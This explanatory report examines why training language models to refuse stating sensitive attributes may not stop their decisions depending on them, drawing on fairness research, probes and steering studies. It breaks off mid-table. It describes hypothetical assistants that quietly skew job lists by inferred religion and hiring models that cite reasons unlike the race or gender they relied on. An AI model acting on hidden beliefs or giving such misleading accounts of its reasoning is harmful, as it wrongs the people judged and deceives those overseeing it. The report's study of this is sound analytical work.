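# Why blocking explicit outputs may not prevent a model acting on a belief

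## What is a belief that a model acts on but does not state?

Large language models (LLMs) produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Companies deploy them as assistants that answer questions, recommend products and jobs, and help people judge applications. A sensitive attribute is a fact about a person, such as race, religion or health, that should not affect a given decision. Developers train LLMs to decline to state or guess certain sensitive attributes, and to reject stereotypes when a user asks about them. Even if a model never names a sensitive attribute, its recommendations may depend on it. Researchers in algorithmic fairness met a similar problem before LLM assistants existed. They deleted sensitive attributes from datasets and found that other information in the data often served as a proxy for them.

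Suppose a user asks an assistant for help finding work and mentions in passing that a fasting month begins next week. The assistant declines when asked to guess the user's religion. But when asked for ten suitable jobs, it lists more warehouse jobs and fewer management jobs than it does for another user whose messages are identical except that they don't mention fasting.

Some of that difference could be harmless. A person about to fast may want to avoid heavy work in the afternoon, so an assistant that suggests evening shifts is responding to what the user told it. But a month of fasting has no bearing on whether someone can manage a team. If management jobs disappear from the list, a natural explanation is that the remark changed the model's internal representation of the user's religion, which then changed the list. Alternatively, the model may have learned to associate fasting directly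 with certain jobs, without using religion as an intermediate step.

### Beliefs about a person and beliefs about a group

A model can act on an unstated belief about an individual, such as "this user is Muslim" or "this applicant is a woman", or about a group, such as "women leave jobs sooner". A decision can require both kinds of belief.

Suppose a model estimates whether an applicant will leave within two years. The CV does not give the applicant's gender, but it contains hints. Let *w* be the probability that the applicant is a woman, given the CV, and let *a* and *b* be the leaving rates that the model associates with women and with men. If the hints matter only through gender, the estimate is

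*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

A hint that raises *w* therefore raises the estimate by the change in *w* multiplied by (*a* − *b*). If the leaving rates are 30% for women and 20% for men, a mention of a women's football club that moves *w* from 50% to 90% moves the estimate from 25% to 29%, which is enough to reorder two close candidates. The effect is zero if the model has no hint of the applicant's gender, or if it associates the same leaving rate with men and women. Language models probably do not carry out this calculation explicitly, but it shows that the influence depends on both the hint and the belief about the group.

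Developers can restrict statements of either kind. An example for individuals is GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that accepts speech. According to its safety document, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to infer a speaker's race, religious beliefs, intelligence or criminal history, reasoning that a recording cannot settle such things. OpenAI trained it to give hedged answers about accent or nationality, which a recording might reveal. The share of correct responses rose by 24 percentage points over an early version. The training could be very effective on direct questions. *The Model Hears You* (2025) describes tests in which GPT-4o refused every request to name a speaker's gender, across 43 synthetic voices and three wordings of the question.

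Restrictions on statements about groups are looser than those on statements about individuals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, forbids language that demeans people for their race, religion or gender. It also requires the model to answer a question about average SAT scores by ethnicity with the actual figures, and treats a refusal as a violation. A model that follows the rules for both individuals and groups will decline to guess one student's ethnicity but will give the averages.

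A model's refusal to answer is weak evidence about the processing that preceded it. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) point out in *Hidden Signals in Language* that an assistant may appear to make no assumptions when it dodges a question about a user's age, but the reply reveals nothing about its internal processing. In their tests, even simple classifiers detected signs of age and gender in Reddit comments.

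### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of steps called layers. At each layer, the model moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones and recomputes every list. The model uses the final list at the last position to calculate a probability for each possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one position, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. Activations depend on the text, while the weights, which are the numbers that govern the computation, change only during training.

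A list of numbers can also serve as coordinates, just as two numbers give a point on a map. If activations for texts by Muslim users tend to lie further along some line through this space than activations for texts by other people, that line is a direction for being Muslim. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to find such a direction. Researchers collect activations for texts whose authors' religion they know, then fit the weighted sum of the numbers that best separates the groups. The probe receives only the activations, not the text.

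### A working definition

In this report, a belief is an internal state that changes with the evidence about a claim and affects what the model does. For example, a belief about a user's religion would shift one way if the user mentioned a fasting month and another way if they mentioned singing in a church choir. The term implies nothing about consciousness.

Philosophers have proposed stricter tests. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four standards, each of which a model's internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

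- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the state should mostly be true, on questions where they have reason to expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the decoded answer should survive rephrasing and respect logic. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: one method of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
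- Use: the model should draw on the state, in a role suited to a belief, when it works out what to write.

No single standard is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell built to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true. The probes did well on the original sentences, which contained no negations, but accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences about common facts. The probes had evidently detected something that coincided with truth in the original dataset but not elsewhere. A probe for religion could similarly pick up a writing style or a country of origin instead.

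Beliefs about groups are also hard to test for, because testing a probe's accuracy requires claims with settled answers, and many stereotypes are false, vague or in dispute. Researchers would have to validate the probe on plain facts and then apply it to contested claims, which works only if the model represents truth in a reasonably uniform way. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that it does not, from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction for truth differed even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

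A less demanding account may fit beliefs about individuals better. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss one by Harding, who studied how models represent grammatical properties such as singular and plural. Harding says a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the state could in principle be wrong. The user in the example might be fasting to keep a spouse company. The model's internal state would then be wrong about the user's religion, but it could still change the job list.

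Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that language models have beliefs. Shanahan argues that a bare language model does not really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Bender and Koller question whether a system trained on text alone can grasp what words refer to. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan's argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth in some domains because it helped them reproduce. Predicting text well might also require tracking the truth. They leave open whether any current model meets their standards for belief, and say that if none does, talk of belief would not be much help. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because whether a remark about fasting changes a list of jobs is a question about inputs and outputs, and the answer matters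 to the user under any theory of belief.

### Encoded and used

A model encodes an attribute if an observer can read the attribute from the model's internal state, for instance with a linear probe. It uses the attribute if changing the attribute's internal representation changes the output. Much confusion about bias in language models comes from treating evidence of encoding as evidence of use.

For example, after the word "People", a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher can edit the activation for "People" so that it represents a singular noun, and check whether the prediction switches to "is". If it does, the model was using the representation. The equivalent test for the job seeker would be to find the direction for religion, shift the activation along it without changing the text, and see whether the management posts return. Without this test, a successful probe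 is weak evidence that religion affected the list. The user's own words are evidence of religion, so a probe would very likely find some trace of it in the activations even if it had no effect. An unsuccessful probe is not conclusive either, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

Testers can look for this influence without examining the model's internals by using a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that differ only in a cue to the attribute. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives an example in which a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice for a score out of five, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria. If the model gives Mike's proof a 5 and Maria's a 4.5, it has broken the rule on fairness. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so one comparison proves little, and testers need many runs and many pairs.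 A consistent gap shows that the cue affects the score but not which attribute is responsible, because "Maria" suggests a gender and may also suggest an ethnicity or a first language.

A third place to look is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. It sometimes contains beliefs that the answer omits. OpenAI does not show users this text, except perhaps in summary, partly because it may include reasoning about answers that would break the rules. A belief can also affect the answer without appearing in either, because the chain of thought is itself output and need not record everything that shaped the result. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews candidates, recommends whom to hire and explains why. It might rely on race or gender while citing entirely different reasons, and a reader of the explanation would have no way to tell.

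### Three ways to block a statement

Developers commonly use three methods to keep a model from stating a belief, and each acts at a different point.

Refusal training changes the model's weights after pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. In a typical version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, people or another model rate them, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If raters prefer a polite refusal to a guess about someone's religion, the model learns to refuse in most cases.

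A model processes an instruction in the prompt along with the rest of the text, so the instruction changes the activations for that conversation but not the weights. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to guess the gender, race and social status of people who had written neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. Many models guessed freely, but an instruction encouraging them to abstain substantially reduced the guesses without retraining.

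An output filter is a separate program that inspects what the model has produced and blocks or rewrites it, without changing the model's weights or activations. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) notes that OpenAI added such classifiers to GPT-4o on top of refusal training. Such a filter might catch the sentence "you are probably Muslim", but it would let through a list of ten jobs, even if the model had chosen them based on that belief.

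Developers' written policies also differ in what they cover. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) describes a Google feature that lets the Gemini assistant draw on a user's email and photos, and writes that the model "aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health". Gemini will still discuss such data if the user asks. Venkatachary also lists a known fault in which the model relies too heavily on an inference. For example, when asked to plan a trip to Australia, it may build the itinerary around coffee shops because the user likes them. A taste for coffee is not sensitive, but as in the job seeker's case, an inference the user did not ask for has influenced a recommendation.

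Other policies limit what a model stores. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes one under which the assistant Claude does not, by default, save information about a user's health, race or religious beliefs to memory. This keeps Claude from recalling a remark about fasting in later conversations, but it can still use the remark in the current one.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its formal framework for model behavior (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), has separate rules for statements and decisions. The privacy rule bars the model from answering requests for sensitive information about people. The fairness rule bars it from showing preference based on "demographic details or protected traits" when helping with a decision, unless the law or the context requires it. The assistant in the example obeys the privacy rule but breaks the fairness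 rule. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

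## Why does removing a sensitive attribute not stop a decision from depending on it?

Fairness through unawareness means leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs to a decision. A bank that follows this policy deletes the race column from its records before training a model to predict who will repay a loan. The policy is easy to apply and audit, and it prevents the model from lowering an applicant's score because of the entry in the race column. But it often fails to prevent subtler discrimination, because the remaining columns can carry the same information, which computer scientists call redundant encoding.

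*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes this problem in online advertising. When a company personalizes adverts using months or years of someone's activity, they wrote, membership in a demographic group may be "embedded holographically" in that history. Each fragment of a hologram stores a version of the whole image, so cutting out one piece does not remove the picture. For instance, deleting a gay Facebook user's entries for their own sex and the sex they are interested in would almost certainly not hide that they are gay. An informal study known as "Gaydar" had used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Dwork and colleagues added that such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

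*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects fairness through unawareness for the same reason. Its proposed method uses the sensitive attribute to adjust a trained model's decisions.

### How training recovers a deleted attribute

Training adjusts a model until its predictions match past outcomes as closely as possible. If race or gender helped to predict those outcomes, deleting it leaves errors that training can reduce by putting more weight on correlated features. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of an imaginary start-up that predicts people's income from their DNA. DNA reveals ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the US, so a model could do better than chance. It would be relying on ancestry even though its developers never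 supplied that information, and deleting a few genetic markers would not stop the model from doing so.

In the earlier example of predicting whether an applicant will leave within two years, gender affected the estimate only through *w*, the probability that the applicant is a woman. When the data include gender, *w* is either 1 or 0. After gender is removed, the best available *w* is the probability given everything else in the record. If the rest of the record makes gender nearly certain, *w* is still close to 1 or 0 and the estimates hardly change. Barocas and colleagues describe the result as an essentially equivalent classifier. If the rest of the record contains no information about gender, *w* is the same for everyone and gender has no effect. Most real datasets fall between these two cases.

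Deleting the obvious proxies as well may achieve little. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that a model without access to the intuitive proxies for a predictive attribute will rely on less intuitive ones. Those features are also hard to guess. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) mention a study of Boston mortgage applications in which the ordinary inputs to loan pricing predicted race better than zip code, the standard example of a proxy for race.

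### How weak signals add up

A feature that barely helps to guess an attribute by itself can still contribute to a good guess when combined with others. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visiting Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the US when they wrote. Nobody could reliably guess a person's gender from that fact alone, but a browsing history contains many such facts.

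A simple model shows how quickly they can accumulate. Take two groups of equal size, such as men and women, and *n* features that each follow a bell curve within each group. Scale every feature so that its standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary, is 1. Let the average for women be higher than the average for men by *d* on every feature, and let any two features have a correlation of *r* among people of the same gender. Since all the features are equally informative, the best method is to add them up and guess "woman" if the total is closer to the women's average than to the men's. Its accuracy follows in three steps:

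- The two average totals differ by *n* × *d*, because each feature contributes *d*.
- Within each group, the variance of the total (its standard deviation squared) is *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*. Each feature contributes 1, plus *r* for each of the *n* − 1 features it correlates with.
- Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives *d* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)). The cutoff is halfway between the two averages, so it lies half that many standard deviations from each.

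The share of people whom the method classifies correctly is therefore

Φ( (*d*/2) × √( *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ) )

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its average. The table gives the accuracy when *d* is 0.2, a small difference.

| Number of features | Accuracy if *r* = 0 | Accuracy if *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 69% | 63% |
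| 100 | 84% | 66% |
| 400 | 98% | 67% |

If 400 features are independent and each predicts gender barely better than a coin toss, together they predict it correctly 98% of the time. A correlation of only 0.05 between features cuts this to 67%, and accuracy stays at or below about 67% however many features are used. Summing the features tends to cancel out independent variation but not shared variation. For example, if some people browse the web more than others, all their counts are higher, and a man who browses a lot can resemble the average woman on every feature.

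Deleting a sensitive attribute does reduce its influence on a decision when the remaining data give only poor hints about it. Suppose again that the leaving rates are 30% for women and 20% for men, so a model that has the applicants' gender gives women estimates 10 points higher. If the model has only a guess at gender, which it weights by how often such guesses are right, the gap depends on their accuracy. Women's estimates are still about 9 points higher on average if the guesses are 98% accurate, but the gap falls to about 5 points at 84% accuracy and about 1 point at 67%. In general, the fraction of the gap that remains is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the accuracy.

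The formula assumes that all features are equally weak and equally correlated, but real features vary in both. One strong feature can be as informative as hundreds of weak ones. A single feature on which the groups differed by four standard deviations would also give 98% accuracy. Some features are informative only in combination, which adding them up would miss. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that the language a person speaks at home is a much better clue to whether they are an immigrant when combined with the country they live in. A model restricted to weighted sums might struggle to use such a combination, but a more flexible model could.

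### Evidence from health records

Cheng and colleagues noticed that the textbook argument depends on the features being independent, and that researchers had rarely tested it on large real-world datasets. They started with primary-care records for more than 7.7 million US patients and kept the 5,178,620 who met their criteria, which included a recorded surname and a self-reported race. They then trained models to predict race from increasingly detailed information.

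The most basic model used 21 features derived from names and addresses. These were public statistics on how common a first name or surname is among people of each race, and on who lives in each small census area. The richest model used 1,232 features, including age, language, insurance, allergies, blood pressure, 1,000 diagnosis codes and 55 medical procedure codes.

Adding the other features to name and address made little difference. The model's average score rose from 0.933 to 0.944 on a standard measure of how well it identifies members of each group without mislabeling others, where 1 is perfect. Three-quarters of the patients were white, so this average is a poor guide to how well the model identifies minorities. It recognized 40% of Black patients from name and address alone and 44% with all the features. The share of its "Black" labels that were correct rose from 74% to 79%.

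This is good evidence that a big dataset is not enough to make a sensitive attribute predictable with certainty. Diagnoses, vital signs and insurance plans overlap with one another and with what an address already reveals, so a thousand such features carry much less information than a thousand independent ones would. Cheng and colleagues conclude that redundant encoding depends less on the amount of data than on whether the data contain a few particularly informative features.

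But the result does not show that fairness through unawareness works. Name and address were themselves informative, so a company that deletes race from its records but keeps names and addresses still has much of the information. Models without name and address could still predict race to some extent, but never as well. Adding data on insurance and doctor's visits produced only a small average gain, but it increased the number of patients the model recognized in one small group, American Indians and Alaska Natives, by about 45%.

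Cheng and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other settings, and that they could not use everything in the records. Other kinds of medical data can reveal more about race. They cite Gichoya and colleagues, whose models predicted race from X-rays with scores of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adam and colleagues' models scored up to 0.83 at distinguishing Black from white patients using clinicians' notes, although more than 40 physicians could not do this from the same notes. However, Duffy and colleagues could predict age and sex from heart ultrasounds but could not reliably predict race.

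Of these, clinical notes are the most like a language model's input. People who write to an assistant often mention a name or a place, and their dialect and cultural references may reveal as much about their race as a surname does. A few sentences might well reveal more about someone's race than a thousand diagnosis codes, since names and places were the strong cues in Cheng and colleagues' data.

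### When does relying on a proxy count as acting on the attribute?

Redundant encoding lets a model depend on an attribute it was not given. But a model that uses a feature correlated with race is not necessarily acting on race, because almost every useful feature correlates with race to some extent. Tschantz surveyed the definitions researchers have proposed for when a feature counts as a proxy, and broke them into elements. The table applies these elements to a bank whose model scores loan applicants on zip code, income and repayment history, but not race.

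| Element | In the lending example |
|---|---|
| Capacity | Zip code predicts race among the bank's applicants. |
| Proxy use | An applicant's zip code affects their score. |
| Target unused | The model does not receive race as an input. |
| Bottom-line impact | Scores differ by race. |
| Consequential use | Using zip code is what makes the scores differ by race. |
| Capacity-induced use | The model relies on zip code because zip code predicts race. |
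| Substitution | The model relies on zip code because the bank withheld race. |

How well a feature can serve as a proxy for a sensitive attribute varies between populations. A feature might correlate with race in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole, so whether it can serve as a proxy for race depends on where a bank lends.

Capacity and use together are a weak standard for calling an input a proxy. Tschantz's counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The result correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anemia would rely on it heavily. But it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, because the variant has far more to do with the disease than race does.

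Capacity-induced use and substitution are closer to what people usually mean when they say that zip code is standing in for race, but both are hard to test. An auditor could retrain the bank's model with race included. If zip code loses weight, it may have been standing in for race. But some training methods split the weight between features that carry the same information. Tschantz notes that ridge regression, for example, can give two equally informative features a weight of 0.5 each, but gives either one a weight of 1 if the other is missing. The auditor could then conclude that either feature was a proxy for the other, depending on which one was in the original model.

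### Three definitions of proxy discrimination

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination by the reason a feature is useful. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group campaigning for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants. These variants are highly predictive of certain cancers, and group members are relatively likely to have them in their families. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer added applicants' genetic risk to the model, but would probably predict claims as well as before if it added their race instead. Prince and Schwarcz therefore say the insurer is discriminating by genetics but not by race, even if Black applicants end up paying more.

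An insurer that trains a model only to minimize claims may discriminate by proxy without intending to or knowing it. This differs from redlining, in which financial firms deliberately refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) treats a proxy as a feature that the sensitive attribute influences and that, in the analyst's judgment, should not affect the decision. A model exhibits proxy discrimination if the distribution of its predictions changes when someone sets the proxy to a different value and lets everything that depends on it change too.

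Under this definition, deleting a proxy can leave its influence intact. Suppose the bank's score is

*u* × *P* + *v* × *X*

where *P* is 1 for applicants in a certain zip code and 0 for everyone else, and *X* is the number of payments an applicant has missed. Suppose also that living in the zip code causes *k* extra missed payments on average, perhaps because local jobs are insecure. The total effect of the zip code on the score is then *u* + *v* × *k*. Deleting zip code from the inputs sets *u* to zero but leaves *v* × *k*. If each missed payment costs 5 points and the zip code causes two of them, living there still costs an applicant 10 points on average. To cancel the effect, the bank would have to keep zip code in the model and add 10 points for people who live there. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that deleting the proxy is enough if it does not affect any of the other features.

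An analyst who uses this definition has to make assumptions about causes. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a lower share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department they did slightly better than men. Whether gender had an unacceptable influence on admissions depends partly on whether it is acceptable for gender to affect admissions through choice of department. Kilbertus and colleagues call a feature a resolving variable if the attribute may acceptably influence the decision through it. They show that different causal structures can produce identical statistics, so even when people agree on the resolving variables, statistics alone cannot always determine whether the attribute influences the decision by another route.

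Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look for proxies inside the model. By their definition, a program uses a proxy if the result of one of its intermediate steps is strongly associated with the attribute and changing that result can change the output. This resembles the distinction between encoded and used, except that the association must run in both directions, so the result must predict race and race must predict the result. A bank that lends to a mixture of mostly white and mostly Black zip codes is therefore not using a proxy, even though each applicant's full zip code is a clue to their race.

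The approach of Datta and colleagues can also detect discrimination that doesn't show in the outcomes. In one of their examples, a bank uses zip codes to favor white applicants, then hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one and are less likely to accept, so that offers are no longer associated with race. Comparing approval rates would not reveal the discrimination, but the bank's program still contains a step that sorts applicants by race. Datta and colleagues leave the final judgment to human experts, who may excuse a proxy for reasons such as business necessity.

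The three definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a factory closes in a mostly Black part of the city, residents of every race begin to default more often, and the bank's model lowers the score for that zip code. Adding race to the model would not make zip code less useful, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination by race, even if Black applicants are the most affected. Kilbertus and colleagues would, if the analyst had decided that zip code should not affect the score. Datta and colleagues would call it proxy use if the step involving zip code was associated strongly enough with race, then ask an expert whether it was acceptable.

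The underlying disagreement about what counts as "proxy discrimination" is whether it matters why a feature is useful, or only that a feature linked to race affects the decision. Tschantz thinks no single definition is correct. He suggests that the term fits better as more of the elements hold, and he finds no firm cutoff.

Datta and colleagues' approach seems the easiest to adapt to language models, because researchers with access to a model can read and edit its activations. Prince and Schwarcz's test requires a version of the model that controls for the attribute, and Kilbertus and colleagues' test requires a causal account of how people's circumstances arise. But Datta and colleagues designed their method for programs such as decision trees and logistic regressions, whose steps are much easier to list than a language model's. They also acknowledge that it can miss cases where many separate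 proxies each have a weak influence but together have a strong one. A language model that responded to dozens of small cues in a user's writing might be such a case.

### Legal distinctions and legitimate uses

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and that business necessity does not justify. European law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favorable treatment because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Indirect discrimination does not require intent. Deleting an attribute helps a company defend itself against claims of disparate treatment or direct discrimination.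 Disparate impact law seems better suited to redundant encoding, but Prince and Schwarcz argue that it is not an effective check, because a firm whose model predicts well can usually show business necessity.

Disparate impact has also lost much of its federal support in the US. In April 2025 the White House told agencies to eliminate it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Lenders who deliberately adopt neutral criteria as proxies can still be liable for disparate treatment, and the rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws unchanged,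 according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026.

These changes face opposition in the courts and the states. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued over the lending rule on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block it, saying it would push lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, so workers can still sue even if agencies do not.

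Some decisions should depend on attributes that would be off limits in others. Barocas and colleagues point out that the right medication sometimes differs by race when race correlates with the underlying causes of a condition, so forcing prescriptions to be uncorrelated with race could harm patients. Deleting race would then be a mistake even if no other feature encoded it. Similarly, if the job seeker who mentioned a fasting month has diabetes and asks when to take insulin, the assistant should account for the fast.

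## Does the same argument hold for a model trained to refuse?

A credit-scoring model only outputs a score, but a language model can both describe people and make decisions about them, and refusal training mainly affects the descriptions. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) compares the result to implicit bias in humans, who may sincerely reject a stereotype and still act on it. It argues that alignment training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to behave as they want, leaves a biased association "intact to drive its decisions". The argument doesn't depend on the comparison with humans, because it can also be based on how a language model produces its output.

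### The argument in steps

1. The model computes an internal state, *h*, from the text. For the job seeker, *h* includes whatever the model has computed from the remark about fasting.
2. One function of *h* produces statements about the attribute, such as an answer to "What is my religion?"
3. Another function of *h* produces decisions, such as the list of ten jobs.
4. Refusal training rewards and penalizes statements. It changes decisions only if it changes *h*, or if its lesson generalizes to the function that produces decisions.

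The first three steps follow from the design of most language models. The activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position. If the remark about fasting comes before the user's question, its activations are the same whether the user then asks for a guess at their religion or for a list of jobs. But the same weights compute the two functions, so training on one can affect the other, and only experiments can show how much.

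A made-up case shows what is at stake. Suppose a model screens applications, and *h* contains an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely an applicant is to belong to a certain group. The estimate averages 0.8 for members of the group and 0.2 for everyone else. The model adds 0.5 times the estimate to the log-odds of acceptance, which are the natural logarithm of the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. The average difference in log-odds is then

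0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3

If an applicant with an estimate of 0.5 has a 50% chance of acceptance, a typical member of the group has log-odds of 0.15 and a typical non-member has −0.15. These correspond to chances of 53.7% and 46.3%, a gap of about 7.5 percentage points. The calculation doesn't depend on how often the model names the group, so the gap is the same whether the model always answers questions about group membership or always refuses.

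When about 10% of applicants are accepted, the same difference in log-odds produces a smaller gap of 2.7 percentage points. But members of the group are then about 31% more likely to be accepted than non-members, compared with 16% when about half of applicants are accepted.

Training could narrow the gap by bringing the estimates closer together or by reducing their weight in the decision. The table shows some possibilities around a 50% acceptance rate.

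| Effect of training | Average estimates | Weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only changes whether the model names the group | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 7.5 points |
| Makes the estimates less distinct | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 points |
| Halves the weight | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 3.7 points |
| Makes the estimates less distinct but triples the weight | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.5 | 7.5 points |

The last row shows that probes can mislead. A researcher who measured only the model's estimates would conclude that training had made it less sensitive to group membership, even though its decisions had not changed.

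### Refusing compared with deleting a column

When a bank deletes the race column, its model has to infer race from other features and may do so poorly, so deletion usually weakens race's influence at least a little. Refusal training by itself leaves an attribute's influence intact because it removes nothing from the input. If the job seeker had written "I'm Muslim" instead of mentioning a fast, the model would still receive that sentence when it chose the jobs.

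Deletion is also much harder with text. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines fairness through unawareness for a language model as giving the same output with and without the parts of the input that refer to a social group. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that this is impossible for models trained on ordinary writing. Their example is a sentence about Alice, whose childhood in Portugal made a trip to South America easy for her. Cutting the mention of Portugal makes the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Subtler cues would be even harder to remove. For instance, people in groups of lower social status tend to use first-person pronouns more often, and Spanish and German nouns have grammatical gender.

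It is fair to call cleaning an entire training set "impossible", but the word is too strong for a single decision. An employer can remove some of the strongest cues by stripping the name and photograph from a CV before a model receives it, whereas refusal training leaves those cues in the CV.

Unlike a credit-scoring model, which has only columns of numbers and a record of who repaid, a language model has trained on employment law, court judgments and arguments about fairness, so it can learn that discrimination is wrong. Training it to decline to guess people's religion might strengthen a general norm that religion should not count against anyone, and that norm might then affect how it chooses jobs for people. The analogy with deleted columns is therefore a good reason to expect a language model to keep acting on beliefs it has been trained not to state, but it doesn't prove that this will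 happen.

Blocking statements would block the influence too if at least one of three conditions held:

- The decision passes through the blocked text, so the model cannot act on the attribute without first writing it down.
- Training a model not to say something generalizes to not using it.
- Training removes the representation that statements and decisions share.

### Can a model refuse without changing what it represents?

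The argument assumes that a model can change what it says about something while its representation of that thing stays the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this assumption on Llama and Qwen models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They asked whether a model's representation of a request as harmful is the same as its tendency to refuse.

They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled those for accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. The model had represented the harm and still complied. It also refused some harmless requests that it had represented as harmless.

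Zhao and colleagues next extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and steered the model with each by adding it to the activations as the model ran. Either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish their effects, the researchers appended a question for the model to answer with "Certainly" or "No", asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering toward harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering toward refusal generally left it at "No".

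The second result is less clear than the first. A reader of the LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would not. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to elicit refusal words directly, and that they chose the question so the two directions would push toward opposite answers. But if the refusal direction makes "No" more likely whatever the question, a "No" is weak evidence that the model's assessment of the request stayed the same. The change to "Certainly" is better evidence, because a direction that only produced refusals would not cause it.

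Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied between kinds of harm, while the refusal direction was more consistent. If models use the same general refusal mechanism when they decline to guess someone's religion, developers could strengthen that mechanism without affecting how the models represent religion. These experiments alone don't justify extending the result to religion, because harmfulness is a property of a request and religion is a property of a person. They also did not measure whether harmfulness influenced any decision other than whether to refuse.

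### Concepts that a prompt forbids

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) examines what happens to a concept when a prompt tells a model to avoid it. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found the thought harder to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They wrote 136 prompts covering 17 concepts, including weapons, religion and self-harm, each in five versions. For the white bear, the basic version was a request to describe an arctic environment. The other four added an instruction to include a white bear, not to mention one, not to allude to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers.

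The researchers trained linear probes to detect each concept in the model's activations, and separately measured how close the model's output was in meaning to the concept. The probe scores below range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over all positions in the text, at the layer where forbidding the concept made the most difference.

| Version of the prompt | Probe score | Outputs that name the concept | Similarity of output to the concept |
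|---|---|---|---|
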